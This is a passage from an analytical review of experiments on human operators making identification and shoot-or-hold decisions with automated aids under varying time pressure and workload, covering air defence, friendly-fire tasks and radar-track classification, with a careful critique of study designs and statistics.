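The targeting experiments kept the pace constant, so they can't show whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow bad advice. Mastrianni and colleagues review two experiments that varied the time available. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of each task, and people with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's advice only after people had made a first decision, and people with more time were more willing to change their minds and accept it. In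 both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. Time pressure could therefore make a radar operator rely more on an aid that labels the track immediately, and less on one that gives its label after the operator has formed a view. However, the participants in both experiments were not experts, and their tasks included predicting students' grades and estimating counts.

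### An aircraft every four seconds

More than twenty years before the targeting study, the US Army paid for an experiment that varied tempo. In the early 1980s, crews of the Army's older IHAWK missile batteries identified almost every aircraft themselves. The newer Patriot's computer could do nearly all of the identification, and the officer in charge seldom overrode it. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, set out to test arrangements between these extremes.

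Twenty-four people from schools and universities in Northern Virginia took part and earned six cents for each aircraft they classified correctly. Aircraft moved down a simulated radar screen and took about a minute to come within missile range. A new one appeared every 11 seconds in the slow condition, which put 6 on the screen at once, and every 4 seconds in the fast condition, which put 15 on the screen. The deadline for each aircraft was the same in both conditions, but in the fast one people had to divide their time among more aircraft.

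Five cues hinted at whether an aircraft was hostile. Four of them, such as whether it was flying in a safe corridor, pointed the right way 60 per cent of the time, and the computer used only these. The fifth was the side of the screen on which the aircraft appeared. It was right 76 per cent of the time, and people had to learn its value through practice. The experiment compared four divisions of labour:

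- *Manual.* The operator identified every aircraft, and the system fired only at those whose number the operator typed in.
- *Override.* The computer labelled every aircraft friendly or hostile and destroyed the hostile ones, unless the operator reversed the label.
- *Screening.* The computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of its four cues agreed, and left the rest to the operator.
- *Computer alone.* The researchers calculated how well the computer would do without a person.

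In weapons terminology, the manual operator was in the loop and the override operator was on the loop. The table covers the hardest cases, in which the computer's four cues were tied two against two. The best strategy in these ties is to follow the fifth cue, and the table gives the share of ties in which the final decision did so.

| Division of labour | New aircraft every 11 seconds | New aircraft every 4 seconds |
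|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Override | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Screening | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Computer alone | 50% | 50% |

At the slow pace, the three arrangements that included a person did about equally well. At the fast pace, manual performance fell by about one standard deviation, override performance fell by less, and screening held steady. Screening clearly beat manual work there, but its lead over override could have been chance, since a gap that size would occur about 7 times in 100 if the two were equal. The gaps in correct identifications are smaller than the table suggests, because the fifth cue was wrong 24 per cent of the time. Allowing for that error, the manual operators' fall from 74.6 to 61.3 works out to a fall from about 63 per cent correct to about 56.

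Under the simulation's probabilities, the four cues tied for about 35 per cent of the aircraft. When aircraft appeared every 4 seconds, the computer therefore passed a tie to the operator about every 11.6 seconds, almost exactly the pace of the slow manual condition. Screening may have protected operators from the higher tempo by reducing the rate at which aircraft reached them.

This protection could have a drawback if screening also made people more likely to trust the computer's bad labels. For about one aircraft in five, three of the computer's cues pointed one way and the stronger fifth cue pointed the other. The computer gave these aircraft a firm label that was right only about 42 per cent of the time, and a careful operator would have reversed it. Chinnis and colleagues analysed only the ties, so their figures do not show whether screening increased trust in these labels.

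The experiment's design also guaranteed some benefit from including people, because the designers gave them a useful cue that the computer lacked. Participants learned after every aircraft whether they had been right, which real crews seldom do. The scoring gave equal weight to shooting down a friend and letting an enemy through. The report describes how IHAWK crews apply rules of engagement, but the operators in the simulation had none to follow.

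### Help that comes on when the operator falls behind

Screening gave the operator the same kind of help at every pace. Adaptive automation instead takes on more work when the person seems overloaded. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested this approach in a simulation in which one person supervised a drone and a ground robot during five-minute missions. The drone found targets, which vanished unless the operator identified them within six seconds. The robot stopped seven times and waited for instructions. The operator also received radio messages, some of which needed an answer. Now and then an icon on the map jumped to a new place, and the operator had to press a key when they noticed.

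In a first experiment, 16 people without automated help flew missions with either 10 or 20 drone targets, which meant one target every 30 seconds or one every 15. The six-second limit stayed the same. The faster pace had no significant effect on how quickly or accurately people identified the targets, which took them about a second and a half each. But they noticed fewer changes on the map. When the robot was not demanding attention, they noticed 42 per cent of the changes with 10 targets and 28 per cent with 20.

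The main experiment, with 16 people, varied the difficulty of the radio task but kept the number of targets at 20, so it did not vary threat tempo. Halfway through some missions, a recognition system took over identifying targets. It always came on in the "static" condition, but in the "adaptive" condition it came on only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. The figures below are for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which people rated after each mission.

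| Measure | No aid | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Relieving people of one task freed attention for the others, a large and plausible effect. The further gain from the adaptive aid is much harder to explain. Nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so the aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and in those missions people got the same help at the same point as in the static condition. The help itself therefore can't explain why people noticed more map changes with the adaptive aid, and the study gives little support to the idea that timing the aid to the individual made it more effective. The adaptive aid also did not help more when the radio task was harder, although the researchers had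 predicted that it would.

The recognition system made no reported errors in this experiment, so we don't know whether people would have caught them. The targeting experiments suggest reason for concern, because if an aid comes on when its supervisor is already missing things, that person is poorly placed to check it.

### An automated partner with a changing delay

Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology varied how long an automated agent waits before it acts in a tablet game called Space Navigator. Spaceships appear at the edge of the screen, and the player draws each one a route to the planet of its colour. If the player has not drawn a route within the set time, the agent draws a straight line to the planet. The agent ignores other ships, so the player has to notice and redraw any route that would cause a collision.

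Goodman, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, tested 36 people in a game where a new ship appeared every two seconds. A person needed 2.6 seconds on average to choose a ship and draw its route, so nobody could be expected to keep up alone. Without the agent, players drew first routes for about 126 of the 150 ships in a game. With an agent that stepped in after two seconds, they drew 23, and the score rose by 39 per cent, a little over one standard deviation.

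Players let the agent draw most of the routes and spent their time correcting them, so the number of redrawn routes doubled. Goodman and colleagues had expected players to keep drawing and to leave the agent only the routes they couldn't manage. Correcting the agent worked well, partly because its straight-line routes went wrong in predictable ways, so players could see a collision coming. A wrong "hostile" label on a radar track gives no such warning. The no-fly zones were the closest thing to a rule in the game, but crossing one only took points off the total score.

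The tempo in that experiment was constant, but Canzonetta (2019) varied it in two experiments in *Assessing Artificial Agent Response Time Effects on Human-Agent Teams*. In the first, 14 people played short games with nine combinations of ship arrival rate and agent delay. Averaged over players, the share of the possible score rose with the time between ships (correlation 0.92), and workload fell (−0.96). In individual games, arrival rate and agent delay together explained only about a third of the variation in scores, leaving most of it to differences between players and chance.

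Canzonetta then used these results to design an agent that adjusted its delay to the tempo, and compared it with an agent that always waited 2.6 seconds. In the new experiment, 32 people played 15-minute games in which the time between ships varied among 1.8, 2.6 and 3.4 seconds. Under Canzonetta's formula, the adaptive agent drew a route after about 1.1 seconds at the fastest pace and about 6 seconds at the slowest. The aim was to relieve people when they were overloaded and keep them busy otherwise.

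At the fastest pace, teams with the adaptive agent scored higher and players drew fewer routes, while at the slowest pace players drew more. Over the whole game, the two agents produced about the same score (partial eta squared 0.025), but players reported more workload with the adaptive one (0.274). The 2009 result on workload was the opposite. One difference is that the 2009 recognition system announced itself and then took over a whole task, whereas the adaptive agent changed its timing without any signal, so the player had to keep working out what it would do.

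Players' comments support this explanation. Of the 16 who were not told how the agents behaved, 13 preferred the agent with the fixed delay, and nine called it consistent or predictable. Five of those 13 had scored higher with the adaptive agent. The 16 players who were told how the agents behaved scored lower than the others (partial eta squared 0.128), so explaining the rule may not solve the problem. However, that difference only just reached statistical significance and comes from comparing two small groups of different people, so it may be due to chance.

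### Swarms that grow and shrink

The number of drones an operator has to watch may also change suddenly. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, ran two online studies of this, with 16 and 18 people. Each participant watched seven-second clips of a simulated swarm of drones, in four colours, crossing the screen. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant then reported its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, the swarms had 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. In the second, they had 8 to 24, and the number could change by as many as 16.

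Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy. Workload ratings depended on the direction of the change. A swarm that had just shrunk tended to feel at least as demanding as one that had stayed the same size, while one that had just grown felt no more demanding. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as effort carried over from the previous clip. People may also have anchored each rating on the previous one, which would produce the same pattern without any lasting strain.

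When the swarm changed by eight drones, the pattern in the workload ratings disappeared and a pattern in accuracy appeared. People were less accurate after a sudden increase than when the size had stayed the same, and more accurate after a sudden decrease. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that bigger jumps would move workload ratings further from the baseline, but the ratings moved closer to it. They attribute this to a shock that resets the operator's state of mind, and several participants described large increases as stressful. The explanation remains a guess, because the study had 18 participants and the paper reports averages with standard errors but no effect sizes or significance tests for the main comparisons.

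These studies varied how many objects a person had to watch at once and kept the clip length fixed. Each clip called for one decision, so the threat tempo did not change, and participants had no aid to follow or overrule. Hunt and colleagues also point out that in practice software could do most of this monitoring, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

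## Shoot-or-hold tasks and friendly fire

The aids in the targeting experiments misled people by giving a wrong answer. A person can also be shown the right answer and fire anyway, because firing has become automatic.

Suppose a soldier in a street fight meets a new person every second or two, and nine in ten are enemies. Checking each person carefully slows the soldier in nine encounters to avoid a mistake in the tenth. After several shots in a row, the soldier has the next one half prepared, and the trigger finger is already moving by the time they notice a friendly uniform. Holding fire then means stopping that movement, which also takes time. Psychologists call a response with this kind of head start "prepotent". It should be harder to stop when the tempo is higher, because the gap between shots is shorter, and when a larger share of the people are enemies. Both may rise together in an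 attack, so an experiment has to vary them separately to tell which one causes the mistaken shots.

### Hats, caps and a trigger

Psychologists study habitual responding with go/no-go tasks, in which people respond to most things they see and hold back for a few. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, digits flash in quick succession and participants are supposed to press a key for every digit except 3. The 3s come up about one time in nine, and people press for many of them.

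Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, replaced the task's digits with people. In their first experiment, students with little or no firearms experience carried an infrared gun around one floor of a building, where nine research assistants waited in nine marked zones. Only the foes wore hats. Every assistant aimed at the participant and fired after about a second, so the hat was the only way to tell friend from foe. The students went round four times in each of three conditions, with foes making up 11, 50 or 89 per cent of the encounters.

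In the second experiment, 13 students stood in a hallway facing a doorway 5.8 metres away. Every four seconds an assistant in a balaclava stepped into the doorway for a second and a half. The assistant wore a cap backwards to signal a foe and forwards to signal a friend. The students also did the digit task, pulling the gun's trigger instead of pressing a key, with a new digit every 1.15 seconds.

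| Task | Share of foes | Friends shot | Foes not shot | Average time to fire on a foe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building search, 7 students | 11% | 3.6% | 0% | not measured |
| | 50% | 4.8% | 0% | not measured |
| | 89% | 23.5% | 0% | not measured |
| Doorway, 13 students | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.25 s |
| | 89% | 32.7% | 0.6% | 1.11 s |
| Digits, same 13 students | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.40 s |
| | 89% | 55.4% | 0.4% | 0.32 s |

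In the building search, the percentages work out to about one friend shot per student in all three conditions, so they make the results look more alarming than they were. When 89 per cent of the encounters were with foes, each student met only four friends, and a single mistake counted as 25 per cent. When 11 per cent were with foes, each student met 32 friends. Each friend was therefore much more likely to be shot when foes were common, but the number of incidents stayed about the same. At the doorway, the number did rise with the proportion of foes. Students shot about two of 160 friends when foes were rare and six or seven of 20 when foes were common.

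Students fired sooner when foes were common, and the faster students shot more friends (the correlation between response time and friends shot was −0.64 in the doorway task and −0.78 in the digit task). With 13 people, the doorway figure is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.14 to −0.88. It also compares fast people with slow people, which is weaker evidence than seeing the same person make more mistakes when firing faster.

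Wilson and colleagues attribute the errors to a failure to stop the trigger pull. The students could tell the caps apart, since they chose correctly about 99 per cent of the time when foes were rare. Another explanation, proposed for the digit task, is that people's minds wander, but students in the building search rated themselves as more focused when foes were common. Expectation is harder to rule out. If nine people in ten are foes, "foe" is the best guess before looking, and someone who has to answer early will lean towards it even without a habit of firing. More time to look would reduce errors caused by expectation, while a habit might call for practice at stopping.

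Neither experiment deliberately varied tempo. The closest comparison is between the doorway task, where a target appeared every four seconds, and the digit task, where digits appeared more than three times as fast. Students wrongly fired at 33 per cent of the friends in the doorway and 55 per cent of the 3s. The prepotent-response account predicts more errors at the faster pace, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test of pace.

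The experiments measured rule compliance only in a limited way. Participants had one rule, to fire on people wearing one kind of headgear, and unlike in the Navy's simulations they did not have to give a warning first, so every wrongful shot was both an error and a breach. The rule was also odd, because the "friends" in the building search aimed guns at soldiers and fired them, which is a hostile act under orders like the US standing rules.

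Few studies have tried to repeat the result. In *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends or Foes*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a simulation with seven students, but it appears to be the same building search, so it does not count as a replication. Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) later returned to a computer task in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, where 30 people had to respond to 50, 65, 80 or 95 per cent of the items. Responses got faster as that share rose.

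Extra mental load does not have a consistent effect. *Real life does not always get in the way* (Edgar, 2020) contrasts two studies in which people did the same verbal memory task while responding. Head and Helton found in 2014 that the memory task made people respond wrongly more often in the digit task. Munnik and colleagues found in 2020 that it did not make people shoot more friends, but they hit fewer of the targets they were supposed to shoot. An overloaded person may therefore fire too much or too little. Head and Helton also found that people gave more wrong responses after practising the digit task, so practice is not an obvious cure.

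### Training people to stop

Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, tested a different kind of practice, in which people rehearse stopping. The volunteers, 88 young adults according to Labroots (2015), played a Nintendo Wii shooting game in which civilians appeared among the targets. Before any training, people who shot more civilians tended to be worse at withholding a response they had already started. Questionnaire scores for attentional impulsivity predicted who shot civilians, but scores for motor impulsivity, the "itchy trigger finger", did not. The questionnaire result is compatible with the view of Wilson and colleagues, who blame the motor system, because the questionnaire measures how impulsively someone generally acts, while the doorway task requires the ability to cancel a particular movement.

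Some of the volunteers then did three one-hour sessions on two inhibition tasks, while others practised visual search (finding an item among distractors). When they played the game again, the inhibition group tended to shoot fewer civilians, while the search group did not change. Both groups had played the game before and come in for training, so familiarity with the game or a wish to please the researchers should have helped them equally.

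*The neuroscience of (not) pulling the trigger* (theGIST, 2015) reports that the trained volunteers hit more of the right targets and fewer of the wrong ones, so they did not spare civilians just by shooting less. Training seems to have shifted the whole curve of accuracy against time described earlier, at least in this game.

People who reported the most symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) improved the most. They may have benefited most from the training, but they had also shot more civilians to begin with, which left them more room to improve. Unusually bad scores also tend to move towards the average on a second try, even without training.

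According to Duke Today (2015), the researchers did not yet know which part of the training had made the difference or how long the effect would last. They also did not compare a fast version of the game with a slow one, so it is unclear whether the training would still help if targets came faster. Hamilton, Lambert, Biggs and colleagues point out in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* that the early studies relied on untrained people, simulated weapons or both.

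### An aid that can only confirm friends

A soldier who could identify friends instantly would have less need to stop a shot halfway. Engineers have built identification aids that work on the same principle as the IFF system that failed on the Gettysburg. One for US ground vehicles identified a friend in under a second, and if no answer came, a voice told the shooter that the target was unknown. Armed Forces Journal's *Fix combat ID* proposes a rifle scope that would flash "FRIEND" when a laser pulse found reflective tags on a soldier's helmet and "UNKNOWN" when it did not.

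An "unknown" result from an identify-friend-foe device is easy to misread as "enemy", but the device can only confirm friends, not detect enemies. Bryant and Smith (2011) explain in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* that a target that does not answer may be an enemy, a neutral person, or a friend whose transponder is not working.

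How often "unknown" means an enemy depends on who is nearby. Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly transponder in ten fails. At a checkpoint, 100 people approach, of whom 60 are friends, 30 are civilians and 10 are enemies. The aid returns "unknown" for the 10 enemies, the 30 civilians and 6 of the friends, so only 22 per cent of the "unknowns" are enemies. In an assault on the same post, with the same aid and failure rate but 60 enemies, 10 civilians and 30 friends, the figure is 82 per cent. A soldier who learned to treat "unknown" as "enemy" during an assault would therefore be dangerous at a checkpoint the next day.

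Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable such an aid is. Participants used the aid to identify targets in a simulation. The researchers varied its reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by response bias, the cut-off for "hostile" described earlier. A sensible user fires more readily on an "unknown" when that label nearly always means an enemy than when it often means a friend. Participants who were told the reliability adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves.

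Other experiments with automated aids have had mixed results on how much it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) also found that this improved people's reliance, while Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) and Fletcher and colleagues (2017) found that people still relied on aids inappropriately. Researchers have calculated the reliability figure in different ways, which may explain part of the difference. With a friend-only aid, any figure for how often "unknown" means "enemy" also goes out of date as soon as the mix of people changes.

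Bryant and Smith had 24 people play a soldier at a checkpoint and decide whether to shoot figures who came into view one at a time. They did this without help, with a rifle light that turned blue only for friends, and with a hand-held map that marked each friend with a blue dot. With either aid, people shot a larger share of enemies and a smaller share of friends than they did without help. The two aids did not differ significantly on either measure. But every figure was either a friend or an enemy, and the light came on for every friend, so a dark light always meant an enemy. The experiment therefore did not test the ambiguity that makes these aids risky.

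In a second experiment, also with 24 people, the map showed where each friend had been ten seconds earlier. A friend walking at 1.5 metres a second would be 15 metres from the dot. People still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends. Ten seconds is a short delay, given that Bryant and Smith describe real tracking systems as typically several minutes behind.

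Warning people about the delay did not reduce the number of friends they shot. This seems to count against the idea that disclosure helps, but the order of the rounds weakens the evidence. Everyone did the round without a warning first, so they may have already worked out the delay. A warning that the map is ten seconds old also does not show where a friend is now, whereas a reliability figure can at least help a person judge how readily to fire.

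The participants had written rules of engagement that listed four features for telling friends from potential enemies: weapon, uniform, way of walking, and whether the rifle was aimed. These were closer to a recognition guide than to rules about when force is allowed, since anyone identified as an enemy could be shot on sight. The instructions also stressed speed, with a story about enemies on their way to attack an orphanage, because people in pilot tests had held back for fear of shooting friends. The participants' readiness to fire was therefore partly a result of the instructions. Bryant and Smith did not vary the pace, and they left out response times because they could not tell when a participant had first noticed a figure.

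### Fire orders from a person, a robot and a computer voice

An aid can also tell people outright to fire or hold. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot study of such directives, done for a class project at the University of Virginia. The US Army's plan for fighting vehicles with crews of no more than two prompted the study. The 14 participants were five students, five officer cadets and four soldiers. Each saw 54 scenes containing armed robots, a swarm of drones or a single drone, and had 20 seconds to click on the target or hold fire. The directives came from a person, a small humanoid robot or a computer voice, in separate blocks of 18 scenes. The researchers warned everyone that a directive might be wrong and told them to use their own judgement.

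People identified the enemy correctly 98 to 100 per cent of the time and made the right choice about firing 93 to 97 per cent of the time, whoever or whatever gave the directive. Soldiers averaged 17.3 correct choices out of 18 and students 16.8, a small but statistically significant difference. Soldiers and cadets waited for the whole command before they fired, while the students mostly ignored the directives and decided for themselves. In one scene, which involved a heavy machine gun and an enemy within 1,000 metres of friendly troops, trained participants recognised that they should not fire despite the directive to do so.

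Some soldiers said aloud that they should not shoot and then shot, which resembles the failure to stop that Wilson and colleagues describe. But nothing hurried them in this study. Everybody finished within the 20 seconds, and the computer mixed up which response times belonged to which scenes, so the experiment provides no evidence about time pressure. The workload results are also unusable, because the paper reports the lowest workload of the three for the robot in one place and the highest in another.

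The paper uses "directive compliance" to mean following the aid, and it is a weak test of that too. To measure obedience, a study would need to report how often people followed wrong directives, but the published scores combine right and wrong ones. To measure rule compliance, it would need to give people a rule, have some directives break it, and count the breaches. The participants had little guidance on the rules. One soldier lost a mark for firing on an unarmed enemy soldier, although the law of war generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers even when they are unarmed. If the scenario had a stricter rule, the participants needed to know it, and Camacho and colleagues recommend more training in the "laws of engagement" for future participants.

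In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army research paper, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested people's choices in battlefield simulations in 2024, with and without AI that detects, tracks and labels objects on screen. The labels had no significant effect on whether people chose to shoot. The scenes were fairly simple and people felt confident in what they could see, so they had little reason to consult the labels. A faster pace might change that, but the experiments did not test pace.

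### Soldiers who hurried

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that vary the target rate or the time allowed to respond in an aided shoot-or-hold task are hard to find, if any exist. The closest substitutes are two slightly older US Army experiments that used nearly the same task at very different speeds.

*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) tested 40 soldiers in virtual reality. They watched a figure walk towards them and decided from its camouflage whether to shoot or let it pass. The uniforms blended a friendly and an enemy pattern to different degrees, so some were easy to identify and others almost impossible. In some rounds a yellow box or a soft glow marked the figure, and also marked some civilians by mistake. Neither marking made much difference. The soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average to decide, most of the 16 to 22 seconds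 the figure needed to reach them.

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tried to make decisions faster and more realistic by showing the soldiers a running score, moving the farthest starting point closer, and ending about one trial in 200 without warning, with the enemy shooting or the friend disappearing. The average response time fell to 3.3 seconds. The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

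| Uniform | 2022, 15.7 seconds on average | 2024, 3.3 seconds on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (100% one pattern) | 6.6% | 27% |
| Mixed (65% one pattern) | 12.2% | 30% |
| Nearly even (51% one pattern) | 50% | 48% |

Errors rose where a longer look could have resolved the uncertainty and stayed at chance where it could not, which is the pattern haste would produce. But the two studies tested different soldiers, and the second also had a harder side task and a new kind of aid, so the comparison can't establish that speed caused the errors.

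The new aid was a running estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, shown as a bar or as a row of ten dots above the box. It started out vague and became more accurate as the figure approached. At the walking speed in the first study, the figure covered only about ten metres in three seconds, so a soldier who answered at that point had seen the estimate when it was close to its least accurate.

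Soldiers may have relied on the estimate anyway. When a figure in a clear uniform started far away, their "enemy" calls were wrong about 18 per cent of the time with the plain box and 33 per cent with the dots. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Gardony and colleagues interpret it as growing trust in the aid when the target is hard to see. Soldiers were more careful about calling such a figure an enemy than a friend only when they didn't have the estimate.

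## Sorting radar tracks by a written rule as the load rises

The two Army experiments with camouflaged figures differed in much more than speed. A Canadian experiment made a cleaner comparison by giving the same people the same job at four paces. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) asked volunteers to label every track on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. Each round lasted two minutes and held 6, 9, 12 or 15 tracks. After three practice rounds, everyone did 24 rounds, six at each load, in random order. They could rest between rounds, so fatigue should not have affected the comparison much.

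The experiment therefore varied tempo. The deadline applied to the whole round, so people could choose which tracks to do first and how long to spend on each. The 28 volunteers answered public advertisements and earned 25 Canadian dollars each. Their median age was 26, and nothing suggests they had worked with radar before.

### A decision tree in place of orders

Clicking on a track brought up its speed, altitude, origin, weapons, electronic emissions, reply to an identification query and other details. The volunteers had a decision tree for labeling the track from these details. Each question in the tree was about one value, and the answer led to either another question or a label. Every track took four or five questions.

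The tree is the closest thing in the experiment to rules of engagement, since it is a written instruction that operators must apply as it stands. It covers only identification, so nobody had to warn an aircraft or decide whether to fire. The simulator imitates an older one, the Simulated Combat Control System, which represents the work of tactical coordinators on Canadian frigates. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) used the older version in *Supporting dynamic change detection* and let people launch missiles with a single click. They acknowledge that a real engagement would involve many safeguards and intermediate steps.

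An operator who followed Kaza's decision tree perfectly would still miss 13 per cent of hostile tracks and classify 4.6 per cent of harmless tracks as hostile, because of how the tree was written.

The task that Kaza and colleagues used separates accuracy from rule compliance, which most laboratory tasks of this kind do not. An operator can follow the rule and be wrong, or skip half of it and be right by luck. In the version that Vallières and colleagues used, an aircraft was hostile if four or five of its five cues were threatening, uncertain if two or three were, and non-hostile otherwise. The rule defined the right answer, so anyone who followed it was correct. Kaza and colleagues scored operators' labels only against the truth. Also comparing them with the labels the decision tree gives would have measured compliance, and the simulator presumably held the data to do it. Kaza and colleagues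 do not report the time spent on each track either, so the published results concern only accuracy.

A decision tree is a reasonable format for such a rule. *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task* found that decision trees described and predicted how individuals classified aircraft in a simulated naval air-defence task better than the usual linear models did. The complexity of a person's tree was correlated with their response times, which is expected if each question takes time to answer.

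### Ten tracks and a coin

In preliminary tests, people took 9 to 15 seconds on average to work through the tree. Kaza and colleagues used this to build a very simple model before running the experiment. The model assumes that every track takes 12 seconds, so a person can finish ten in a two-minute round. With up to ten tracks, the person follows the tree on all of them. With more than ten, the person follows the tree on ten picked at random, and the computer labels the rest hostile or non-hostile with roughly even odds. In the experiment, the computer did the same with any track that a volunteer had left unlabelled.

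The predictions are weighted averages. With 12 tracks, ten are sorted by the decision tree and two by a coin flip. The true positive rate is (10 × 87% + 2 × 50%) ÷ 12, or about 81 per cent, and the false positive rate is (10 × 4.6% + 2 × 50%) ÷ 12, or about 12 per cent. With 15 tracks, five are sorted by a coin flip, and the rates become about 75 and 20 per cent.

These changes look modest until one asks what a "hostile" label is worth. Suppose 100 tracks come in, of which 20 are hostile.

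| Tracks per round | Tracks the person decides by the tree | Hostile tracks called hostile, of 20 | Harmless tracks called hostile, of 80 | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 100% | 17.4 | 3.7 | 17% |
| 12 | 83% | 16.2 | 9.7 | 38% |
| 15 | 67% | 14.9 | 15.8 | 51% |

At 15 tracks a round, about half of the tracks called hostile are harmless. This is mostly due to the false positive rate, because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones four to one. Overall accuracy does not reflect the problem. The person has applied the rule to only 67 of the 100 tracks, but 79 labels are still correct because a coin flip gets half of the others right.

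The measured rates were within 0.1 of the model's at all four loads, which counts as a successful prediction because the model came before the measurements. But 0.1 is a wide margin here. The model's true positive rate falls by only six percentage points between 9 and 12 tracks, so the measured rate could show no decline over that range and still be within 0.1 of the model's.

### Worse judgement or unfinished work

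In the model, the person reads each track as carefully at a load of 15 as at 6 but runs out of time. At the highest load, about 17 of the 21 errors per 100 tracks come from coin flips.

The opposite account fits almost as well. In an invented example, volunteers facing 15 tracks speed up to ten seconds each by skipping a question or two. They finish 12 tracks, but their rates on those tracks worsen to 80 and 12 per cent. With the coin deciding the last three, the totals are 74 and 20 per cent, practically the same as the model's 75 and 20. Kaza and colleagues list mistakes in following the tree and skipped steps among the things that may go wrong at high load. Error rates for only the tracks that people labelled themselves, along with the number they finished at each load, would help tell the two accounts apart, but the paper gives neither.

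Operators who run out of time need fewer tracks or faster displays. Those who cut corners may also need training or a display that makes skipped steps obvious.

The coin adds its own distortion. Kaza and colleagues say they chose it for convenience and that other rules might suit other applications. For a crew, how to treat an unlabelled track is a major design decision. The next table shows three possible defaults applied to the same 100 tracks at 15 a round.

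| What happens to an unfinished track | Hostile tracks called hostile, of 20 | Harmless tracks called hostile, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer flips a coin | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Counts as non-hostile | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| Counts as hostile | 18.3 | 29.1 |

If unfinished tracks count as non-hostile, which is roughly what happens with a person in the loop, the false positive rate falls as the load rises. If they count as hostile, as they might with a person on the loop, more than a third of the harmless tracks are mislabeled. All three results come from the same operator performance and differ only in how unfinished tracks are counted.

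Kaza and colleagues also discarded the data of 10 of the 28 volunteers, who had finished less than 55 per cent of their 252 tracks. These ten averaged fewer than six tracks a round, so if they were working the whole time, they needed more than 20 seconds a track. By the same arithmetic, someone who finishes five tracks a round would have a true positive rate of 62 per cent and a false positive rate of 35 per cent at the highest load. These ten may not have been trying, and a navy might never give them the job. But the 12-second operator describes only the 18 people who were left, and the volunteers as a group were probably slower.

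### Counting red squares at sea

A second Canadian project gives some idea of how well people apply a written rule at a nominally slower pace. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) tested 39 people, most of them students, and analysed data from 35 after excluding four low outliers. Participants had to classify 30 contacts on a map as friendly, uncertain or suspect in each 12-minute scenario.

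Participants classified each contact by counting red squares. Each square marked a suspicious value on one of seven features, such as whether the contact was broadcasting its identity. Up to two squares meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. Participants could see the rule in a training scenario but had to remember it in the three that followed.

Participants classified an average of 81 per cent of the contacts correctly, with scenario averages from 77 to 85 per cent. As in the older simulator, the rule defined the right answer, so accuracy effectively measures compliance with the rule. Having the rule in view during training made little difference. Accuracy in training was 82.5 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from the average of the later scenarios, though people found training less demanding.

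Thirty contacts in 12 minutes is five every two minutes, which is fewer than in Kaza's lightest round. The real pace was higher because features could change a third and two thirds of the way through. Someone who rechecked every contact after each change would have made 90 assessments, one every eight seconds. Kaza's volunteers could not work that quickly with their tree, although counting squares is presumably faster than using the tree. Schulze and colleagues did not vary the number of contacts or the time, so their study provides no evidence about the effect of tempo. They recorded how long people took to classify contacts and how many they left out, but have not yet reported either.

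People usually erred towards the less threatening class, calling suspect contacts uncertain and uncertain ones friendly. They recognised at least 95 per cent of the friendly contacts in every scenario but only 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect ones. When they did call a contact suspect, they were right about 90 per cent of the time or more. Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy that avoids overstating threats. Careless counting would produce the same pattern, though, because it's easier to overlook a red square than to see one that isn't there. The difference would matter to a ship's captain, because new orders could change a strategy but wouldn't correct careless counting.

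Either way, the lean toward misses is a reason for caution about Kaza's model. A coin flip produces errors in both directions, and when most traffic is harmless, most of those errors are false alarms. People who are behind or careless may mostly miss threats.

Schulze and colleagues designed this phase as a baseline without AI. In the next phases, a system that learns from experts' past decisions will recommend a class for each contact, and later also show a confidence level for each recommendation.

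### Which tracks to hand over

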